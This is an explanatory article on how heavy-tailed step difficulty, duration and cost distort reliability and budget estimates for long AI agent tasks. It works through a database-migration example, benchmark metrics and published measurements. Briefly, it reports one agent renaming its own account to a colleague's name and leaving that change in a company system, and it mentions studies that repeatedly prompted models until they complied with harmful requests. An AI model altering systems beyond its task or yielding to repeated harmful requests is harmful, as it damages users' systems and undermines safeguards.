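# How heavy-tailed step difficulty undermines reliability estimates for long agentic tasks

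## What does a reliability figure for a long agent task measure?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a message, and choose its next action based on the result. Companies and researchers now give agents tasks that take tens to thousands of actions, and they want to know how often an agent will finish one correctly. They usually report a single number. It may be the share of test tasks the agent completed, or an estimate of how often it should get a long series of actions right, calculated from how often it gets a typical one right. Both numbers are averages, which describe very unequal things badly. The actions in a long task can be very unequal, because most are routine while a few may be far harder, slower or more dangerous than the rest.

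### Agents, steps, runs and tasks

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that builds the model's input, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. A reliability figure therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model may have a different figure in a different harness.

A task is a piece of work with defined inputs and a test of success. A run is one complete attempt at a task. A step is one action by the agent together with its observed result, and a subtask is a group of steps within a task that has its own checkable outcome.

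Suppose a company wants an agent to move its 20,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent inspects the old tables, matches the old fields to the new ones, converts dates and telephone numbers, merges duplicate customers, copies everything across, compares the two databases, points the company's website at the new database and deletes the old database. Say this takes 100 steps. Merging the duplicates is a subtask because anyone can check afterwards whether two records share an email address. The task succeeds if every customer appears exactly once in the new database, with the right details, and the website works.

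An agent may report that the migration is complete when 300 customers are missing. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. The test can also be stricter than a user would expect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business workflows, a run passes only if it makes exactly the required changes and no incorrect extra ones, and a crash of the testing software counts as a failure of the agent. Figures from two benchmarks may differ only because the benchmarks define success differently.

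The length of a task is also harder to measure than it looks. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a high step count may be a symptom of trouble. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also doesn't count repetition as length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. By that standard, the migration is long because a decision about a field at step 10 still matters at step 90, not because there are 20,000 records.

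### The familiar calculation

If an agent carries out each step of an N-step task correctly with probability p, it gets every step right with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, the 100-step migration succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves instead for the task length at which success drops to a chosen level s. With step accuracy p, that length is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 69 steps. The chance of success is 50.5% after 68 steps and just under 50% after 69. For the same s, the length is 7 steps at p = 0.9 and 693 at p = 0.999. The paper draws the optimistic lesson that when step accuracy is already high, a gain that looks negligible on a short test can multiply the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

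The same arithmetic is easier to follow as a sum. The hazard of a step, h, is minus the natural logarithm of its success rate, p. A step with p = 0.99 has a hazard of about 0.01. Multiplying success rates is equivalent to adding hazards, so 100 such steps have a total hazard of about 1, and the chance that all of them succeed is about e^(−1), or 37% again.

Reliability engineers have long used this rule for machines whose parts all have to work. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, calls it the series model and says it applies only when the parts fail independently and the first failure brings down the whole system. For agents, the calculation depends on four assumptions, each of which can be false.

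One assumption is that every step has the same success rate. Only the shortcut p^N requires this. The series model multiplies the reliabilities of the parts, which can differ, so multiplying the separately measured success rates of the steps or subtasks gives the independent-step prediction for a task. In the migration, p^N would assign a success rate of 0.99 both to listing the tables and to deciding whether two customers called J. Smith are the same person.

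Independence means that success at one step doesn't change the probability of success at another. But if the agent misreads the old date format at step 12, the mistake carries into every later step that uses a date, and a vague instruction from the company may cause errors at several steps. Sinha and colleagues assume constant, independent accuracy only for the derivation. In their experiments, models kept a running total over many turns, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

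The calculation also leaves out recovery. An agent that counts the records after copying them can notice a shortfall and copy again, so the run takes longer but still succeeds. An engineering example from NIST illustrates how much recovery can matter. A space probe's computer fails at a constant rate, once in 30 months on average, so it survives a two-year mission with probability 0.45. Adding an identical spare that switches on when the original fails raises the probability to 0.81.

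Finally, using p^N assumes that every step must succeed. But agents also reread files, run unnecessary checks and try approaches they later abandon, and an error in one of these steps may do no harm. The engineering counterpart is a system that works if at least r of its n parts work.

These assumptions can bias the estimate in either direction. Ignoring recovery and counting unnecessary steps make p^N too pessimistic. Dependence between steps can make the true figure higher or lower than p^N. Differences in success rate between steps can also do this, depending on how the single value of p was estimated.

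### Success over repeated runs

The alternative is to run whole tasks and count the successes. A language model's output varies between runs, so evaluators usually run each task several times. Three measures summarise the results, each a probability averaged over tasks. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, which suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that passes. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which users need the same good result every time.

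An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs on every task has a pass@1 of 75%, a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25^3, or 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75^3, or 42%. A second agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds in 50% of runs on the other half also has a pass@1 of 75%, but its pass@3 is 94% and its pass^3 is 56%. Anthropic's guide says that by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. That is roughly right for the first agent, but the second agent's pass^k stays above 50% for any k because it always succeeds on half of the tasks.

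Real results look more like the uneven case. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench retail results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, of 61% for success on a single run and 25% for success on all eight of eight runs (the paper mislabels the second figure pass@8). If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The gap suggests that the agent almost always succeeds on some tasks and almost always fails on others, which can't be seen from the 61% figure alone.

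Raising the observed success rate to a power is a poor way to estimate pass^k from few runs. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the migration and three succeed. Of the four ways to pick three of those runs, only one avoids the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. Computing 0.75^3 instead gives 42%. Counting subsets is correct on average, whereas the shortcut overestimates pass^k. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k underestimates it, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) showed when it proposed the subset count for that measure.

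Another widely used figure, METR's 50% time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80% success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

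### Typical values and heavy tails

Whether an average is informative depends on the values it summarises. The mean of a set of values is their sum divided by their number. The median is the middle value, with half the values below it and half above. A quantile generalises the median to other fractions. For example, 95% of the values lie below the 0.95 quantile, and the median is the 0.5 quantile.

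The mean and median heights of adults are nearly equal, so it hardly matters which we call typical. No individual can shift either one much. The tallest person on record stood 2.72 metres, and adding him to a group of 1,679 ordinary adults would raise their mean height by less than a millimetre.

Insurance losses behave differently. *Uncovering a generalised gamma distribution* (2023) summarises Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990, including 1,679 losses of building contents. The median contents loss was 0.58 million kroner, the mean 1.71 million and the largest 132 million. The largest loss accounted for between 4% and 5% of the total. The median describes a typical fire well, but an insurer that had set aside that amount for every fire would have held about a third of the money it needed.

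A distribution has a heavy tail when the chance of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, if P(X > x) is the chance that the quantity X exceeds x, then P(X > x) multiplied by e^(μx) grows without bound as x increases, for every positive μ. For example, two services could both have a mean wait of ten minutes, one with a light tail and the other with a heavy tail. In the light-tailed service, waits follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of waiting more than an hour is about 0.25%. In the heavy-tailed service, the chance of waiting more than x minutes is 1/(1 + x/10)^2, which is about 2% for an hour. The chance of waiting more than ten hours is about 1 in 3,700 in the heavy-tailed service, while in the light-tailed service such a wait would in practice never happen.

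A mean above the median does not establish a heavy tail, since the light-tailed exponential distribution has a mean 44% above its median. Sums give a better intuition. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) explains that an unusually large sum of light-tailed values usually comes from many somewhat large values, while with heavy tails it usually comes from a single enormous one. Nair, Wierman and Zwart write in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that people still treat heavy-tailed patterns as surprising, although they appear throughout economic, natural and social data.

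### Failure, time and damage

Three quantities in an agent's run can have a heavy tail, and they may peak at different steps. The first is the chance that a step fails. Strictly, only the step's hazard can have a heavy tail, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while hazard has no upper limit and is infinite for a step the agent cannot do at all. A step with a 50% chance of failing has as much hazard as 69 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. In the migration, the hard step may be deciding which duplicate customers to merge.

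The time and money a step takes are separate from its reliability. Copying the records may almost never fail but take five hours, when the median step takes twenty seconds. Anthropic's guide therefore lists the number of turns, tokens (the units of text that a model processes and users pay for) and delay as measures to track alongside the pass or fail grade.

A reliability figure also leaves out how much damage a failure does. Deleting the old database takes a second, and the agent will nearly always delete the right one. If it deletes the wrong one and no backup exists, the company loses its customer records, which is far worse than a migration that stops halfway. Wang and colleagues describe a real run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else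 and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Failing the task did little harm, but the changed account name stayed in the company's system. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, yet a success rate per step would give each of them the same weight as a turn spent waiting. An agent can also do damage while completing its task, and Wang and colleagues count an unauthorised disclosure of information as a safety failure whatever the agent's final answer.

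A step success rate of 0.99, a median step time of twenty seconds and an average cost per failure each summarize a whole distribution with one value. This is harmless for heights, but an insurer that does it for fire losses can end up with a third of the money it needs. When is a typical value enough to describe the distribution of an agent's steps?

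## When does an average step success rate mislead about the whole task?

The average step success rate is enough to estimate success on the whole task when the steps are nearly equally difficult. When their difficulty varies, raising the average to the power of the number of steps can give an estimate that is too high, too low or exactly right, depending on how the hard steps are spread across tasks.

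Suppose each task has two steps, and both must succeed. Half of all steps have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.6, so the mean is 0.75, and squaring it gives an estimated task success rate of 56.25%. If every task contains one step of each kind, the actual rate is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the two steps of a task are always equally hard, the agent succeeds 81% of the time on half of the tasks and 36% of the time on the other half, which averages 58.5%. The estimate is correct if each step is independently and equally likely to be of either kind, because the four possible combinations then have success rates of 81%, 54%, 54% and 36%, which average 56.25%.

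Suppose easy steps succeed with probability m + d and hard steps with probability m − d. A task with one step of each kind succeeds with probability (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d². If half the tasks have two easy steps and half have two hard ones, the average task success rate is m² + d². If a separate coin toss decides whether each step is easy or hard, the average is m². The mean step success rate is m in all three cases, so it isn't enough to determine the task success rate.

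### Hard steps in a single task

The same argument works for a task of any length. Replacing two different success rates with their mean keeps the sum of the rates the same but raises the product by the d² above times the rates of the other steps. Repeating this levels all the steps at the mean rate without ever lowering the product. The true chance of success, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N, is therefore at most (mean p)^N, and the two are equal only if every step has the same rate. This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.

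Suppose that 98 of the 100 steps in the database migration succeed 99.9% of the time, and the other two succeed half the time. Those two steps are deciding which duplicate customers to merge and working out whether an old date field puts the day or the month first. Raising the median step success rate, 0.999, to the 100th power gives an estimate of 90% for the whole task. Doing the same with the mean, 0.989, gives 33%. The true success rate is 0.999^98 × 0.5², or 23%. Only the geometric mean, 0.985, gives the right answer, but calculating it requires the success rates of all 100 steps, which could be multiplied directly instead.

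In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured a similar pattern in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces on a one-row board, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave language models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. The error rate was near zero on most moves but exceeded 50% on a few, for OpenAI's o4-mini at n = 12 and above and for its GPT-5.2 at n = 15. The puzzle takes 168 moves at n = 12, and o4-mini never completed it this way.

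Pushkin and Abbé found no such spikes in the Towers of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the 20-disc version, which takes just over a million moves. They write the chance of an error-free solution as the product of a separate probability for each move, then replace these with a single rate p to work out how their method scales. That simplification is reasonable for a puzzle without spikes in difficulty, but it would have been a poor one for Checkers Jumping.

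### Difficulty drawn afresh at each step

Now suppose the company gives the agent many different 100-step jobs, and each step independently has a 2% chance of being a hard one that the agent gets right half the time. The mean step success rate is still 0.989, and jobs still have two hard steps on average. But the agent now succeeds on 33% of jobs, as the mean predicts. Because the steps' success rates are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so the expected success rate on an N-step job is (mean p)^N.

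These jobs succeed more often than the migration, which succeeds only 23% of the time, because chance spreads the hard steps unevenly among them. About 13% of the jobs have no hard steps. These succeed 90% of the time and account for more than a third of all successes. The median step still has a success rate of 0.999, so anyone who relies on the median still expects 90% of the jobs to succeed.

The mean step success rate accurately predicts the success rate across the whole collection of jobs, but it can be badly wrong for any one of them. A job with no hard steps succeeds 90% of the time, one with two succeeds 23% of the time, and one with four succeeds 6% of the time. A company that runs the same job every night repeats the same steps, so an average from a benchmark of varied jobs may be a poor estimate for that job even if it is accurate for the benchmark.

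### Difficulty shared by a whole task

Hard steps may also be concentrated in the same tasks. For example, every step of a database migration may be harder if the database has no documentation. Suppose half of all tasks have 100 steps with a 0.999 success rate per step, and the other half have 100 steps with a 0.98 success rate. The mean step success rate is 0.9895, which predicts a task success rate of 35%. But the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 52% overall.

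This happens because the graph of p^N curves upwards, so a straight line joining the points for the easy and hard tasks lies above the curve between them. The true average of p^N is the midpoint of that line, while (mean p)^N is the point on the curve directly below. By Jensen's inequality, the average of p^N is at least (mean p)^N for any mixture of tasks.

The error grows quickly with task length. With the same two step success rates and only 10 steps, the mean predicts a 90.0% task success rate, and the actual rate is 90.4%, so a check on short tasks would not reveal the problem. With 500 steps, the mean predicts 0.5%, but the actual rate is 30%, because the agent completes 61% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

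There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which agents attempted the same task several times. In 83% of cases all the attempts had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. But this doesn't show that every step of a failed task was hard, because a task with two nearly impossible steps would fail just as consistently as one in which every step was somewhat difficult.

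Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained METR's earlier results with a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. He notes in a footnote that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Averaging the exponential success curves for these tasks would then give a curve with a thicker tail than an exponential, which could be mistaken for evidence that the agent's failure rate falls as it works.

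In real collections of tasks, step difficulty probably varies both within and between tasks, and the two resulting errors can offset each other. Suppose half of the tasks have 100 steps that each succeed with probability 0.999, and the other half are like the migration, with two of their 100 steps succeeding only half the time. The mean step success rate predicts that 55% of tasks will succeed, and the actual rate is 57%. An evaluator who saw how close these figures are might conclude that all the steps are about equally hard, when two steps in half of the tasks cause most of the failures.

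| Tasks of 100 steps | Median step predicts | Mean step predicts | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has 98 steps at 0.999 and two at 0.5 | 90% | 33% | 23% |
| Each step has a 2% chance of being at 0.5, otherwise 0.999 | 90% | 33% | 33% |
| Half of tasks have all steps at 0.999, half all at 0.98 | 35% (midpoint of the two rates) | 35% | 52% |
| Half of tasks have all steps at 0.999, half have two at 0.5 | 90% | 55% | 57% |

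### One large hazard

A step's hazard is minus the natural logarithm of its success rate, and comparing hazards shows which steps matter. In the migration, the 98 easy steps have a hazard of 0.001 each, or 0.098 together. The other two steps, which succeed half the time, have a hazard of 0.693 each, or 1.386 together, which is 93% of the total.

When hazards have a heavy tail, we should expect one or two terms to dominate the total in tasks that go badly. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) says they usually associate it with subexponential distributions, a class that includes most of the heavy-tailed distributions used in practice. For independent draws from one of these distributions, the chance that the sum exceeds x and the chance that the largest term exceeds x become nearly equal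 as x grows. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) notes that mathematicians have also proved the principle for some kinds of correlated terms.

For example, suppose the chance that a step's hazard exceeds x is 0.002/(0.002 + x). If the hazards of two such steps add up to 3, the agent has a 5% chance of getting through both. A split of 3 and 0 has about 140,000 times the probability density of a split of 1.5 and 1.5. With light-tailed, exponential hazards, the two densities would be equal.

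For the same distribution, the predicted success rate on a 100-step task depends on which average is used. The median hazard is 0.002, and using it for every step predicts 82% success. The tail falls so slowly that the mean hazard is infinite, and using that predicts that the agent always fails. The mean success rate per step is 0.9887, which gives the correct average success rate over tasks, 32%, if difficulty is independent from step to step.

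An infinite mean hazard can still leave a success rate of 32% because a run can only fail once. If one step of the migration had a success rate of 0.01, the run would fail at least 99% of the time. Lowering that rate to 0.0001 would double the step's hazard, from 4.6 to 9.2, but reduce the run's chance of success by at most one percentage point. The chance of success in one run therefore depends heavily on how many steps are nearly impossible and very little on how close to impossible they are. How close they are matters much more if the agent may retry a step until it works, since it would need 100 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.01 and 10,000 at 0.0001.

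Hazards should therefore be added up within a task but not averaged across tasks, because a single impossible task in a benchmark makes the mean hazard infinite, however well the agent does on the others.

### What an improvement is worth

Suppose a new model halves the failure rate of the 98 easy steps in the migration, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The whole task's success rate rises only from 22.7% to 23.8%. Even if the easy steps never failed, it could not exceed 25%, because the two hard steps each have an independent 50% chance of failing. Cutting one hard step's failure rate to 0.1% instead would raise the task's success rate from 22.7% to 45%, and doing the same for both would raise it to 90%.

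Sinha and colleagues conclude from the familiar calculation that a tiny gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, but this depends on which steps improve. Halving the failure rate on every step roughly doubles the achievable length. If the failure rate halves only on steps that were already easy, the median step success rate improves, but the agent can finish few tasks that it couldn't finish before.

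Some methods of improving reliability help easy steps more than hard ones. Meyerson and colleagues have a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of the others. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the success rate of a single attempt. With k = 3, a success rate of 0.9 rises to 0.9986. A rate of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any k, and a rate of 0.4 drops to 0.23, because the wrong answer is more likely to reach the k-vote lead first. In the 168-move version of Checkers Jumping, voting of this kind raised o4-mini's success from 0% to only 16%.

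Pushkin and Abbé got 56% with a different method. They had the model plan eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions wherever the votes disagreed, then took a vote over the overlapping plans. Planning ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on the easy moves and more accurate on the hardest ones. A developer who judged this change by average accuracy per move could have rejected it.

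How reliability changes as a task gets longer also depends on the hard steps. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) separate a few key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, from the many easy ones. They conclude that reliability falls much more slowly than a well-known argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun implies. LeCun argued that a model with error rate e on each token produces a correct text of n tokens with probability (1 − e)^n, and so is bound to fail on long outputs.

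That result depends on a further assumption, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Unequal error rates alone can't produce it, because for a fixed text with the same average error rate, they lower the chance of success. Suppose the migration grows to 1,000 steps. If it still has only two hard steps, the agent succeeds 9% of the time. If it has twenty, the agent succeeds about once in three million runs. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so we don't know which kind of growth is typical.

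### Auditing a sample of steps

An evaluator who can't check all 100 steps of the migration might check 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes neither hard step is 80/100 × 79/99, or about 64%. The chance that it includes exactly one is about 32%, and the chance that it includes both is only about 4%.

If the evaluator replays each sampled step often enough to learn its exact success rate, then applies the sample mean to the whole task, the prediction is 90% when the sample contains no hard steps, 7% when it contains one, and 0.5% when it contains both. The sample mean is correct on average over many audits, but no single audit gives a prediction close to the true 23%.

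If the evaluator watches each sampled step only once, the agent looks even more reliable, because it may succeed on a hard step that it fails half the time. The evaluator would record 20 correct steps out of 20 in 79% of such audits. The audit would have to cover 78 of the 100 steps to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two hard steps.

Hard steps can be difficult to identify from the task alone. Pushkin and Abbé compared models' error rates on the same puzzle and found that different models made errors on largely different moves. A list of hard steps made for an older model may therefore be of little use for a newer one.

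### When one step affects another

So far, the steps of a given task have succeeded or failed independently. If failures tend to occur in the same runs instead, more runs have no failed steps, even when each step's success rate stays the same. Suppose a task has 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, so that a run has one failed step on average. If the failures are independent, 37% of runs have no failed steps. If every tenth run has ten failed steps and the rest have none, each step can still succeed 99% of the time, but 90% of runs have no failed steps.

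Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, proved that if steps are associated, a broad kind of positive dependence, the chance that they all succeed is at least the product of their separate success rates. Steps are associated if there is no negative covariance between any two scores that never go down when a failed step becomes a success, such as the number of successful steps and whether the first three all succeeded. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a course at the University of Oslo, add that the effect reverses for backups. When any one of several parts is enough, assuming independence makes the system look more reliable than it is.

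Even when every pair of steps is positively correlated, the chance that all the steps succeed can be lower than the product of their success rates. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, independently, and a third succeeds only when exactly one of them does. Any two of the three are independent, so multiplying the rates gives a 1 in 8 chance that all three succeed, but they never do. Adding a few runs in which all three succeed or all three fail makes every pair positively correlated, and the chance that all three succeed can still be well below 1 in 8.

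Research on language models sometimes wrongly assumes that positive correlation between steps must lower the success rate for the whole task. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the independent calculation as an upper bound for this reason. Khanal and colleagues correctly derive that positive correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more between runs, but conclude that fewer runs will be free of errors. In the example with batches of ten, the number of failures varies more and far more runs are free of errors. The success rate of Khanal and colleagues' agents did fall faster with task length than independence would predict. With fixed step success rates, positive dependence would have slowed that fall, so a likelier explanation is that steps in the longer tasks had lower success rates.

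If every step has to succeed, a run is lost at the first error, so later errors don't change the agent's chance of completing the task. They do lower its average step success rate, and an agent that has gone wrong once may well be more likely to go wrong again. For example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 50% from then on completes 37% of 100-step runs without error, just as it would if mistakes had no effect on later steps. But its average success rate over all steps of all runs is only 81%, and estimating its chance of completing a run from that average gives 0.81^100, which is less than one in a billion.

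So the estimate depends on the conditions under which the step success rates were measured. Wang and colleagues give a form of the product that holds even when steps aren't independent. It multiplies each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Testing steps separately may not reveal these rates. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that a bound averaged over standalone inputs need not hold for the states that earlier stages of a task produce. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), for example, agents passed 74% of chains of 20 subtasks, while their results on the separate subtasks predicted 41%, although lenient grading of the chains probably accounts for part of the difference.

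## How do a few very slow steps distort estimates of time and cost?

In the database migration, copying the records takes five hours. If each of the other 99 steps takes twenty seconds, the whole job takes about five and a half hours. Multiplying the median step time by 100 gives an estimate of only 33 minutes.

A run can only fail once, but it can take any amount of time. If copying took fifty hours, the migration would take about nine times as long, so an estimate of duration depends on both the number of slow steps and how long they take.

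The mean step time, however, is more useful than the mean step success rate, because the expected duration of a task is always the sum of the expected durations of its steps, even when the steps affect one another. But the mean is hard to estimate, since a few slow steps can raise it far above the typical step time and a small sample can easily miss them.

Suppose step times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). With a median of 1 minute and σ = 2, the mean is e², or 7.4 minutes, so 100 steps take 739 minutes on average, not 100. With the same median, the average total is 165 minutes if σ = 1 and 150 hours if σ = 3.

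When σ is 2, the faster half of the steps account for only 2% of the total time. The slowest 1% take more than 100 minutes each and account for 37%. An evaluator who times 20 random steps has an 82% chance of sampling none of the slowest 1%, and in those cases the sample mean is on average 37% too low.

Even an accurate mean is a poor guide to whether a task will meet a deadline. Half of these 100-step tasks finish within roughly ten hours, about a third take longer than the mean of twelve hours, and in nearly 5% of them a single step takes longer than that mean. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, calculate how many tokens each agent in a chain should produce to make the chain as reliable as possible within a time limit. They apply the limit to the expected total time, so a plan that satisfies it could still miss the deadline often. The expected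 total is the right figure for estimating a company's bill for a thousand migrations, but a company that needs its website back by a certain day needs to know the probability that a single migration will finish in time.

### Retrying a step until it works

Retries can create a much heavier tail than that of the lognormal. If each attempt at a step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average.

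Suppose that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, varies between steps and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Half of all first attempts succeed, so the median is one attempt. For a given p, the chance that the first k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(k + 1). One step in a hundred therefore needs more than 99 attempts, and one in a thousand needs more than 999.

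The mean number of attempts is the sum of these chances for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the mean is infinite, even though a step with the average success rate of 0.5 would take only two attempts on average. In a real sample the average is finite, but it tends to rise as the sample grows and includes harder steps. The mean is also very sensitive to the hardest steps. It would be 2.6 attempts if the lowest success rate were 0.1, and 6.9 if the lowest were 0.001.

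In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result. They wanted to explain a discrepancy in how failure rates fall with repeated attempts. The chance that a model still hasn't solved a given problem after k attempts should shrink exponentially with k, but earlier studies had found that the average over many problems shrinks only as a power law, k^(−b).

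They attribute this to a few problems with extremely low success rates, which make up more and more of what remains unsolved. If the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies a power law in the success rates near zero. The uniform example has b = 1, which matches the 1/(k + 1) above. The mean number of attempts is infinite whenever b is 1 or less.

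Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on two existing datasets. In one, a family of small open models called Pythia attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to get models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini to comply with 159 harmful requests. In both, the failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially, while the average failure rate generally followed a power law. The exception was a version of Llama 3, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. It eventually complied with every request, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to produce the tail.

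No experiment can measure arbitrarily low success rates. After 10,000 failed attempts, a problem with a success rate of one in a million looks the same as an impossible one. If some problems are impossible, the average failure rate eventually levels off as attempts increase. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by fitting a distribution to the success rates and requiring it to predict the observed share of problems with no successes. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the average failure rate.

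Later work suggests that infinite means are common. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of several models and datasets by their co-author Noam Levi, in which the exponent was usually below 1. They measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on a set of 164 programming problems. With that exponent, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of unsolved problems by only a little more than half.

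These exponents describe attempts at whole problems, so they may not apply to single steps within a run. An agent's attempts also aren't independent if it reads an error message and changes its approach. That could shorten the tail, or lengthen it if the agent keeps working from a wrong explanation.

### Measured times and costs

Agents' step times vary widely. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten applications, including coding, web browsing and automated research, and found heavy-tailed run times that ranged from seconds to several hours. Within a single run of a coding agent, the longest call to the language model took up to 30 times as long as the shortest. In one such run, the slowest command, which installed a software package, took 171 times as long as the fastest, a small text edit. In half of the applications, tools and other software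 took at least as much time as the model, so much of the delay would have remained even with a faster model.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of total tool-call time. Some of these times include waiting for a person or another agent, so slow software doesn't account for all of the delay.

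AI companies have published similar figures for a wider group of users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the length of turns in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how many hours of Codex work OpenAI's employees start each day.

| Quantity | Median | Mean | High percentiles |
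|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a coding session (Zhu and colleagues) | $0.61 | $9.70 | $178 (99th) |
| Length of a Claude Code turn (Anthropic) | about 45 seconds | not given | over 45 minutes (99.9th) |
| Codex work per OpenAI employee per day (Johnston and colleagues) | 2.5 hours | not given | about 71 hours (99th) |
| Summarising a run's history to save space (Chang and colleagues) | not given | 156 seconds | 161 seconds (95th), 775 seconds (99th) |

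A budget based on the median session cost would have allowed about $2,600 for all the sessions in TraceLab, but they cost about $40,400 at list prices. A lognormal distribution with the same median and mean would have σ = 2.35 and a 99th percentile of about $145, not far below the actual $178. The σ = 2 used in the earlier example is therefore not extreme, at least for whole sessions.

Much of this tail comes from long sessions rather than expensive steps. The median session contained one user request, and the 99th-percentile session contained 137. The mean cost was about three times the median for a single request and sixteen times the median for a session.

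A high percentile can change without the median changing. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. One high percentile can also be a poor guide to another. In the last row of the table, the 95th percentile is barely above the mean, but the 99th is almost five times as high. The Codex figures are per person rather than per run, so an employee can exceed 24 hours in a day by running several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues also leave out any gap of more than 30 minutes, which removes waits for the user but could also remove the slowest steps.

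A slow step can make the next one more expensive. A model rereads the history of the run at every step, and providers usually charge about a tenth of the normal price for text that is still in a temporary cache. If step 10 of the migration produces a long list of tables, the model rereads it at each of the 90 later steps, which adds about nine times the original price. These cached rereads made up 59.5% of the cost in TraceLab. In the service that Chang and colleagues studied, the cache expires after five minutes. If a step or a wait for the user lasts longer, the model has to process the whole history again at full price. Chang and colleagues attribute 31.5% of the cost of the coding sessions in their data to expired caches.

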